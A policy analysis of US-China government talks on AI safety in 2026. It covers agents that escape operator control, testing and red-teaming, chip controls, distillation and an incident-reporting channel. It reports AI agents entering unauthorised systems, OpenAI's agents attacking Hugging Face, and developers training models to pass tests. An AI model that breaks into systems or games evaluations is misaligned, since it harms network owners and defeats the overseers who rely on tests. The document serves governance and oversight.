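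This subject is treacherous because an escaped agent can look, from outside, exactly like one that an intelligence service sent. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The reverse is just as possible, because a government caught hacking could claim that a laboratory had lost control of its agent, and the country under suspicion would hold most of the evidence. The two sides should therefore state early in the talks that an explanation does not count as an excuse.

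Negotiators also need to be careful with the word "control". Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel notes that such terms can mean protecting users or protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. It would be safer to describe an event, such as an agent entering a computer system that its operators had not authorised it to enter. Engineers in both countries can recognise such an event without agreeing on what control means.

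### Methods of testing models before release

Testing was on Bessent's agenda for his meeting with He Lifeng in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). China's standards committee already tells companies to evaluate their generative AI services before offering them. Xiao recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation. If both sides contribute, Cai would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

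Whether the two governments should discuss a test depends on what the test is for. A rival would gain little from learning how to check that an agent stops when its operator tells it to, but could gain more from learning how to test a model's ability to break into defended networks. The two governments could compare how they design tests, how many attempts they allow and how they report doubtful results. Each could also run the same harmless sample test on its own models and show the other how it did so. The questions used in sensitive tests should stay secret, partly because a developer could train a model to pass them. So should classified thresholds and the results for particular models.

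Sceptics in Washington have a good argument that the country that is behind would learn more from an exchange on testing dangerous abilities. To measure such an ability properly, a tester has to draw it out, and knowing how to do that is part of knowing how to build a strong model. The American documents in the 2025 comparison expressed particular concern about inadvertently advancing adversaries' cyber abilities. This is a reason to begin with tests of safeguards and obedience, and to leave tests of offensive ability until later or exclude them altogether.

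The two governments also have opposite weaknesses at home. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese rules on adversarial testing apply to all kinds of AI systems, while American efforts concentrate on powerful models with both military and civilian uses. China can order its companies to test their systems, but as of 2024 it had not focused those tests on the gravest dangers. The United States has focused on those dangers for longer, but its main testing centre depends on voluntary agreements.

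### The pace of frontier development

Both governments have already rejected calls to slow down. Bessent said in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Trump gave no sign that the "joint guardrails" he promised after Shenzhen would limit the pace of AI development.

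A slowdown fails as a subject for talks mainly because each side most fears the other's lead. The slowdown would have to be equal, and to check this, each government would have to count the other's chips and learn its training plans. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He expects Beijing to suspect that the plan is a covert way to contain China's rise. He points to nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity rather than negotiating while behind.

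The case for discussing the pace of AI development anyway is serious. If laboratories test too little because they are in a hurry, pace causes most of the other dangers, and talks that avoid it can address only the consequences. The heads of several American laboratories have asked for coordination with China. Official talks might be able to cover a small part of the subject, such as what test result would justify holding a model back. Both governments could describe their published rules on this without revealing training schedules, computing stocks or plans for future models. The rest is better left to unofficial talks for now.

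| Subject | Both exposed? | Accident or third party? | Safe to discuss? | Can each act at home? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks by non-state actors | Yes | Yes, but hard to separate from state hacking | Repairs yes, open flaws no | Partly; open models are beyond recall | Include, beginning with repairs |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes, though the tests measure different things | Include early |
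| Loss of control of agents | Yes | Yes, if the account is honest | Yes, after repair | Partly; depends on what companies tell their governments | Include early |
| Testing before release | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Methods yes, questions and results no | China can compel, the US mostly cannot | Include as a tool for the subjects above |
| Pace of development | Yes, but each fears the other's lead more | No | Hardly | Possible, but neither wants to | Leave out, except for reasons to hold back a release |

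### How experienced negotiators see it

Kimmel had thirteen people rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and once for value in reducing serious risks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six had taken part in unofficial talks on AI safety.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. Among the former officials, only two subjects scored above 50 per cent on feasibility: nuclear risk, where the two governments could build on an existing agreement, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every subject. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading subjects were chemical, biological, radiological,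 nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

This broadly supports putting misuse near the top, but the panel is small and Kimmel recruited it through his own contacts and their referrals. All seven officials were American, so their scores reflect what American negotiators expect of China, not what China would accept. The survey also isn't independent of the document comparison, because Kimmel took some of its topics from there. Its most valuable finding may be that people who have sat through official talks with Beijing expect less from them than people who have not. A delegation that listens only to AI safety specialists will therefore probably plan for more than the talks can achieve.

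### The quarrels over chips and copying

Two disputes are not on the list of dangers but could keep the talks from reaching anything on it. The older one is about chips. The US government filed its newest chip rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The first part deals with renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced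 Computing* (2026) explains that the control can also cover chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if the centre starts renting them to such a customer.

The other part deals with diversion. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

It is uncertain how firmly the rule will stand. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such sales. Commerce must also enforce a rule it had resisted for some time, according to Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*, which drew on reporting by CNN.

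Washington still licenses sales of the H200, but Beijing has shown limited interest. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, and the foreign share to fall from 34 to 21 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

Distillation is the newer dispute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. Anthropic had alleged that three Chinese companies created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The Next Web repeated these figures, which are Anthropic's own. A day before the White House memo,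 a House committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms by name.

Beijing responded in July that American companies trained their own models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). In September the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, as quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A centre at Fudan University interpreted the April memo as a new round of technology controls under another name.

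Both positions have some merit. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation from American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry. Its report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, also says that the practice is not illegal, is common elsewhere and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Using false accounts to access a model is harder to defend than distillation itself.

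### Whether to link them to the safety talks

Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in the economic channels that already deal with them. The Geneva talks support this view, since the subject took up much of the single day. Trading chips for help against terrorists would also give Beijing a reason to withhold that help until it received the chips, even though it needs protection from terrorists too.

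One argument against leaving technology restrictions out of the talks is that China would then have little reason to send its best people or make difficult concessions. Chinese officials have complained about the restrictions for years, and some American critics already believe that Beijing is content to talk at length and change nothing. Another argument is that the subjects are connected. Computing power helps determine who can build a dangerous model, and any future limit on training would require counting chips.

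Some in Washington also regard chips as leverage. Bessent said in May that keeping the lead over China was of the "utmost importance", and that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, according to Lawder. If he is right, the controls help bring China to the table by preserving that lead, whether or not the talks cover them. To bargain with the controls, however, the administration would have to be willing to loosen them in return for something. It has offered no such trade, and Bessent said in November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. As long as that holds, putting chips on the safety agenda would let Beijing complain about the controls but not negotiate to loosen them.

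That could change. The scarce orders for the H200 suggest that China would concede little in return for second-tier chips. Chinese developers probably value rented computing power abroad more, so the November rule may have given the United States more leverage than the licensed sales did. Nothing on the present agenda would justify relaxing the controls, but an American government that wanted a major Chinese concession on safety, such as a limit on what Chinese developers may release, might decide that some relaxation was a fair exchange.

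### What keeping them out achieved in September

Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side took export controls that it regards as national security matters "off the table" during the September talks. He was describing the trade talks, but the AI dialogue took place under the same mechanism. The Korea Times reported that China's list of eight results from the summit included the AI dialogue but left out China's usual references to American technology restrictions. Kyle Chan of Brookings found the omission strange because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden.

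The summit produced a dialogue without a public fight over chips. The American decision to leave chips out of the talks probably isn't the only reason. Chan attributes China's restraint to growing confidence in its domestic chip industry, in which case Beijing might have stayed quiet anyway. The dialogue also required very little of China.

November was a harder test. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department wrote the new chip rule with the National Security Council. The Commerce Department made a point of saying so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that he got his way only hours before leaving for Asia. China's foreign ministry said that the rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two sides, which it did not specify, according to Xinhua's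 *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Even so, the leaders met as planned, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The separation has therefore survived one deliberate provocation, at least in public. Beijing may only have been delaying its response, as some American officials had expected it to do until Trump had gone home. It had ways to respond, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January.

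In the next round, it would be better to keep the disputes over chips and distillation off the safety agenda and make sure each is discussed elsewhere. Chips can stay in the trade talks. Distillation already had a forum in July, when American commerce officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended the practice and made no firm commitment, but said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft. One part of the distillation dispute belongs in the safety talks. A copied model can acquire a skill without the filters and account checks the original developer placed around it. If a criminal can download the copy, both countries have a problem, regardless of who was right about the copying.

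## Preparing the delegations, the agenda and the unofficial talks

Before a round of talks, a delegation needs a mandate from its leader, a lead official, technical staff, an agreed agenda, rules on what it may share, an agreed readout and a date for the next meeting. In 2026 the two governments settled the mandates and lead officials fairly early, but they were still working on the agenda in November. Much of the rest is not public or may not exist.

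### A mandate from the leaders

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would talk about AI, but only China formally announced the agreement. On 19 May Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had issued nothing comparable, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which pieced together the American position from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that setting them up was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing. Bessent sounded more certain on CNBC, where he spoke of his protocol on non-state actors as a settled plan.

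A remark like Trump's allows an official to talk but doesn't specify what he may agree to. Asia Society took the lack of an American announcement as an early sign that Washington was less ready than Beijing. The silence may also have been deliberate, since a president who calls AI a race has reasons not to publicize talks with his rival. By November, Bessent could say that he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

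Chinese accounts of the talks nearly always mention the "important consensus" of the two heads of state. The phrase is a formula, but ministries probably also read it as permission to act. An American negotiator who wants something from a Chinese ministry should therefore try to get the subject mentioned, even briefly, in whatever the leaders announce.

The full mandate can stay secret. It should specify the subjects of the talks, what the delegation may offer, what it must refer back to the leader, and who settles disputes between agencies at home. The last point matters in Washington, where the Office of the National Cyber Director has been trying to take charge of policy on frontier models and, in Asia Society's view, the National Security Agency (NSA) will insist on a major role.

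### Choosing the lead official

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks because they already led the trade talks. They know each other, have access to their leaders, and can call a meeting without asking another department. According to Mint, Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China as a whole, so he can keep a dispute over another issue from disrupting the AI talks, or at least anticipate it.

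The drawback of having the same officials handle both subjects is that trade can crowd out AI whenever they meet. In New York on 20 September, the two men also had to deal with tariffs, investment and a new Board of Trade. On 6 November they held a video call with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI, although a session of the dialogue was due that month. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and that both governments might want to start with something easy.

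Bessent also has a conflict of roles, because his department helped write the November chip rule. His Chinese counterparts are unlikely to forget this when he asks them to trust him on safety. But a lead official with no influence over chip policy could not have promised them anything about it.

He Lifeng's authority is narrower than his title suggests. According to Asia Society's guide to the Chinese leadership, he oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States, and has informal influence in the economic planning commission. Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him, oversees science and technology. Zhang Guoqing oversees the industry ministry, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the internet regulator. He Lifeng can take a proposal to Xi, but he cannot order the regulator to adopt a test or the army to answer a question.

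Other leads would have different strengths.

- A security council can bring intelligence agencies, armed forces and civilian departments together. The American one did this for Geneva. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a party commission whose members seldom meet foreign officials.
- A foreign ministry knows how to draft commitments and keep a channel going for years. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, which would suit talks on military AI. Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work for the testing and release of commercial models, where so much money is involved.
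- A testing institute would understand the subject best, but it could promise nothing on behalf of its government.

The present arrangement is defensible as long as the two principals delegate some of the work. Each needs a deputy who works only on AI and can meet the other deputy even when trade talks are going badly. The trade side already works somewhat like this. After the New York meeting, Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang said a working group would continue the next day, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Neither government has publicly named a deputy for AI.

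### Finding technical staff

Both countries have people who can test advanced models, but they are scattered. The table draws mainly on Asia Society's survey of the institutions.

| Body | What it can supply | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | The government's largest group of model testers, with access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI | Power over releases; serious contact with Chinese safety researchers |
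| National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories (US) | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk since April 2024 | Freedom to discuss most of what it knows |
| NSA (US) | Deep knowledge of cyber attack and defence | A role that Chinese officials could be comfortable with, since it is an intelligence agency |
| Cyberspace Administration and the national computer emergency team (China) | Security assessments of generative AI services; a hand in the national risk framework | A focus on frontier models, as most of their work concerns content, data and networks |
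| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Model testing and a published method for managing frontier risks | Official authority |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (China) | Safety research, and a director, Zeng Yi, with experience at the United Nations | Authority to negotiate |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (China) | Model testing | Easy dealings with Americans, because Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025 |

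The American gap is mostly a lack of authority. China has the same gap, and its civilian testers also do not seem to have close working relations with the police and security bodies that could let them test a model under secret conditions. A Chinese expert may therefore know less about the most dangerous abilities than an American counterpart does, and may be reluctant to admit it in front of foreigners.

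Since the two countries have no matching institutions, delegates are easier to match by experience. If the subject is agents that escape control, each side should bring somebody who has tested for this and somebody who has had to respond when a test went wrong. The two sides should exchange names a few weeks ahead, so that neither sends an engineer to meet a protocol officer. Asia Society suggests watching whether Beijing includes Zeng, whose presence would be a sign that it wanted a technical discussion.

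The technical staff also need to be present when their principals make promises, because an engineer can quickly point out if nobody knows how to measure something the two sides have just agreed to measure.

### Using what companies know

The people who know most about frontier models work in small teams at the companies that build them. These developers have seen a model fail for months before its release, while a government tester may see it for a few weeks. Asia Society concludes that any agreement will need a way to draw on the developers' knowledge.

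AI companies also have a great deal to gain or lose. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. A company in that position has an interest in how governments define a serious incident. Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of copying its model, so it may favour terms that hurt them. Chinese companies that release their models for anyone to download will resist any rule that treats open release as a danger. The companies' technical evidence may still be true, but a delegation that hears from only one company will pick up that company's view of the problem.

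Companies should brief the delegation but not take part in the negotiation. Their engineers can answer written questions and remain on call during sessions. The government should put the same questions to several competitors and have its own testers check the answers where they can. Keeping companies out of the negotiation also helps diplomatically, because Beijing already suspects that the leading American laboratories are becoming part of the national security state.

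Governments that negotiate without developers may agree to something that developers cannot carry out, or that they quietly ignore because they had no part in it. The risk grows as the talks move from describing dangers to setting duties. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin essay on what the dialogue should take up next, Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would fall directly on companies, so each government would need to know beforehand which ones its companies would accept and which it would have to impose by law.

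### Agreeing on an agenda

The September round shows how a late agenda limits negotiation. Bessent and He met near Seoul in May, days before the Beijing summit, and did not meet in person again until New York, four days before Xi was due at the White House. There Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, as Newsday's *Bessent* (2026) reported. Chinese officials may have seen the idea earlier in private, but they had little time to negotiate over it.

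玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, later quoted a Chinese official close to the negotiations who said much the same. According to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the official said that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account then set out three possible directions for the two governments: working out how to classify and grade AI risks, settling which incidents to report and what should happen if one side fails to report, and bringing AI governance into a wider framework that gives more countries a voice.

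Bessent's list of 10 November, which emphasizes testing and human judgment, overlaps with the Chinese list only on incidents. A commentary account does not set Chinese policy, but one so close to the state is a reasonable guide to what officials are considering. The two sides could sensibly start by grading risks, as China wants, and then exchange testing methods, as the United States wants, because they cannot compare tests until they know which risks they are testing for. The Chinese call for wider participation has no American counterpart and would probably stall a first session.

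Each item on a written agenda should be a question the session can answer. Officials are likely to respond to a heading such as "AI incidents" with speeches. The question "Which of these five past events would each of us have wanted to hear about?" would instead make them compare their judgments, without requiring either government to disclose anything new.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported in November that the teams had been in contact several times, in person and online, about the agenda, the participants and the topics. The article named no source for this. If the report is right, preparation had become more serious than in September.

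### Deciding what each side may share

Officials will share very little if they have to decide on the spot what is safe to share. It helps if each delegation sorts its material for each agenda item beforehand into three groups: documents that anyone may see, information for the other delegation alone, and matters that nobody will discuss. The second group also needs a rule on who may receive the information afterwards. An American expert will speak differently if a Chinese developer will read the notes, and a Chinese official will want to know whether Washington will pass them to its allies.

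Public documents are the easiest place to start, but the two countries do not have equivalent ones to share. China's national risk framework contains a system for grading risks, and Asia Society calls it a natural reference for the talks. The American government's newest method for judging dangerous models is a classified cyber benchmark. If the Chinese side presents its framework and the Americans reply that theirs is secret, the exchange will look one-sided, even if the secrecy is justified. To compensate, the American team could bring published test methods or the safety rules of leading American companies, though a company's rules do not bind the government.

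Lawyers should also review the plan. Under American export rules, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, even if the conversation takes place in Washington. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will say nothing useful. Written clearance for specific topics would let the engineer discuss them.

Some Chinese researchers consider access to models necessary for judging safety, so a delegation needs to prepare its answer to requests for access in advance. It could refuse but offer to explain how it ran a harmless test, what it counted as a failure and how often the model failed. That would address part of the scientific argument for access and show whether the other side was interested in the method.

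### Comparing the readouts

The two governments described every stage of the 2026 talks differently.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | No formal announcement; Trump and Bessent spoke of guardrails in interviews | The foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI |
| New York talks, 20 September | Bessent announced a planned dialogue and an American proposal for reporting incidents | Xinhua reported discussion of issues "relating to AI" |
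| Washington summit, 24 and 25 September | The White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, an incident channel and a further exchange by November | The commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue had already taken place within the trade talks; Chinese reports of the summit used the term artificial intelligence |
| Preparations, 6 to 10 November | Bessent described the planned exchange on testing and human judgment | Xinhua reported the video call on trade and left out AI |
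| Shenzhen summit, 19 November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

China was more forthcoming in May and the United States in New York, so neither is consistently the more secretive side. The notification mechanism was still an American proposal on 20 September, and Xinhua's general wording left Beijing free to change or reject it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) named the subject in its headline, so Chinese editors were not hiding that the talks had covered AI.

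The accounts differ even on when the dialogue began. In New York, Bessent spoke of an agreement to set up a "US-China AI dialogue". Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place during the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House gave the dialogue its new name the following day. China thus counts part of a trade meeting as the first session, while anyone who counts only separate working sessions on AI would find none in September.

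The Shenzhen accounts are harder to reconcile. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets the Chinese wording beside Bessent's. The Chinese wording records what Xi told Trump, whereas Bessent, in a television interview, described an agreement between the two men. The two statements do not contradict each other, but China could later deny having accepted Bessent's version without contradicting its own.

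Both governments could prevent much of this by publishing the same two or three sentences. Translators should check the English against the Chinese before the delegations leave, and each government can then add whatever it likes in a separate statement. The common text should record what the session covered, what each side will do next and who is responsible for it. Negotiating anything more ambitious could take up the whole meeting. Where the sides disagree, they should record the disagreement rather than look for a phrase that hides it.

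### Fixing the next date, and the missing November session

The White House said in September that the next exchange would take place by November. Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication during incidents. In November UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. Caixin published Abiri's essay on the 24th with a caption that still listed the next dialogue for that month.

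By early December there appeared to be no public record that the session took place, such as an announcement, readout or list of participants, and UDN seems to be the only source for the date. The two teams may have met privately or postponed the session without announcing it. Officials might also count their contacts around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The leaders' own meeting there was hardly a working session on AI, since it lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

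The lack of an announcement is still weak evidence that nothing substantial happened. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reported that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week and said a working group on agriculture would follow. The ministry also speaks for the AI dialogue, and it would have had little reason to publicise the trade meeting but conceal an AI session unless that session had gone badly or the two sides had agreed to keep it private.

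If the delegations promise only to meet "by November", they can easily miss the deadline without anyone being at fault. They should leave each session with a day, a place and the names of the two people who will prepare the next one. They should also agree to meet by video within a fixed number of weeks if travel becomes impossible. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, which gives officials a deadline, but if officials meet only when the leaders do, the dialogue will end when the leaders stop meeting.

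### What unofficial talks can add

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began their talks in October 2019, when there were no official talks on AI. The first conveners were John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The participants are mainly former officials and security specialists, with some technologists. They meet in private and publish a small part of what they discuss. The results include essays on limits for military AI and a joint glossary of AI terms.

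The glossary matters because officials had put defining terms on the agenda in Geneva, and experts can do that work over months with little political risk. The series also continued after the official talks lapsed, so when officials took up the subject again, Washington and Beijing had people who knew one another and remembered which arguments had failed.

It is much harder to show that the series changed policy. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the obvious candidate, since the participants had discussed human control of weapons for years before the two leaders endorsed it. Washington did not need Brookings to suggest the idea, because the United States, Britain and France had publicly committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. It is unclear what persuaded Beijing. The talks could plausibly have played a part, because the Chinese foreign ministry depends heavily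 on outside experts, and Asia Society names a Tsinghua institute where Fu is honorary dean as one of the ministry's main sources of advice. But this does not prove that the talks had any influence, and official negotiators had been working on the Lima wording themselves.

Sceptics can fairly say that the people who run and fund such talks like to claim influence that nobody can check. The meetings are closed, and a former official who hears an idea there may also have heard it elsewhere. Convincing evidence would be a phrase that appeared first in a paper from the talks and then in a government draft, or a negotiator's account of using such a phrase. No such evidence is publicly known for the Brookings-Tsinghua series. The series probably made official talks easier to hold, but its effect on what governments agreed remains unproven.

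Other series leave a clearer public record. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries, issued joint statements after meetings at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed statements on red lines, meaning abilities or behaviour that no AI system should have. Anyone can compare those texts with later official ones. The signatories know the technology better than most diplomats, but they have no power over the agencies that would have to enforce a red line.

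Unofficial participants also tend to be optimistic. The Chinese commentary account interviewed people including core participants in such talks, and found them more hopeful about cooperation than a few months earlier. One interviewee, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust first while the federal government moved slowly. California can regulate many of the companies concerned, but it cannot represent the United States on security.

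Unofficial talks are most useful to a delegation preparing the next round when the delegation gives them a specific task. It could ask an existing group to write down, in both languages, what each country would call a major AI risk and to mark where the definitions differ. Both delegations should receive the same paper a month before they meet, so that neither suspects the other of having written it. The group should try out wording that officials do not yet dare to propose, and it should include more people who have tested models than is usual in such talks. It should also keep a dated record of what it sent to whom, so that historians and whoever funds the next series do not have to rely on claims of influence.

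## Building a channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents but announced almost no rules for using it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has one sentence on the channel and gives no starting date.

Eight design choices remain, and the September agreement settled only part of one.

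| Choice | Settled in September? | What officials have indicated |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | No | Bessent speaks of serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| Notification threshold | No | Washington proposed incidents that amount to national security events |
| Who reports to the government at home | No | Nothing |
| Who calls whom | In part | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but nobody has said who will staff the line |
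| What the message contains | No | Nothing |
| How fast it must go | No | "Swiftly", in Bessent's account |
| How the receiver knows it is genuine | No | Nothing |
| What follows | No | Bessent wants protocols for the leading dangers |

Officials added little in the next two months. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover staffing, alert thresholds or follow-up. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* covered military decisions and chips. The White House had not issued a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The two teams may have agreed on more in private.

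### What counts as an incident

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an AI incident could be an accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack that uses AI. A government can report an accident without admitting to anything worse than carelessness, but it will not report an attack that it ordered. The channel can therefore cover deliberate attacks only when criminals or terrorists carry them out.

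The definition should describe what the system did, because investigators can usually establish that well before they know why it happened.

The governments also have to decide which of them must report an incident. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models seems to put the duty on the country that developed the system. If a criminal in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers, Beijing would then have to report something it knew nothing about. It would be more practical to give the duty to the government with the operator or the servers on its territory, because that government can obtain the records.

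### How serious it has to be

American officials and analysts have suggested three different thresholds for reporting an AI incident. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington's proposal of 20 September, under which each government would report incidents serious enough to be national security events. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

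Washington's version leaves the most to judgement, so a government that would rather stay silent can decide that an event did not affect national security. Chan's threshold is clearer and would produce few false alarms, but a warning would come only after someone had been harmed. Triolo's would catch problems early, but it could flood the channel if agents begin to stray into other people's systems every week, and officials who receive too many trivial notices will stop reading them carefully.

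Sorting incidents into two grades would avoid most of this. The two sides could report unauthorised access without visible damage in a regular written exchange, perhaps monthly. Unauthorised access to a hospital, a power grid or a government network, or an agent that its operators cannot stop, would require immediate notice. Grading also suits China because its national framework already grades AI risks.

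### Who reports to the government at home

Each government can tell the other only about AI incidents it knows of. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then would they need a threshold for notifying each other.

China is closer to having a channel for reporting AI incidents. Its rules on network security incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively serious incident and most other operators four hours. But the rules mainly concern attacks on an operator's own network, so it is unclear whether they would cover a laboratory whose AI agent had broken into another organization's network.

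The United States has no general federal duty of this kind for AI developers. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report to a state office does not enable the Treasury to warn Beijing, and 15 days is far too long to wait when an AI agent is still active.

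The administration has so far preferred to request information rather than require it. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American officials intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Companies have some interest in agreeing. In September OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats and emerging vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But a company may be less willing to share information when its own agent causes the incident.

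Bessent also wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to delay reporting those that happen. American aviation offers a partial solution, in which pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule for AI would reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase penalties for those that conceal incidents, without changing what they owe victims.

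### Who calls whom

Bessent and He Lifeng cannot answer a reporting line at night themselves, and Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI could interpret an American notice but is not a crisis centre. The State Department has run a crisis centre since 1988. It was built to exchange arms control notices with Moscow around the clock and could also carry AI notices. China's national computer emergency team has handled network incidents, but its duty officers would need to be able to contact He's office directly.

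The State Department centre has already carried similar messages about cyber incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed to this use in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through the centre about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but did not become less hostile. A channel can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does much less against a government that is acting deliberately.

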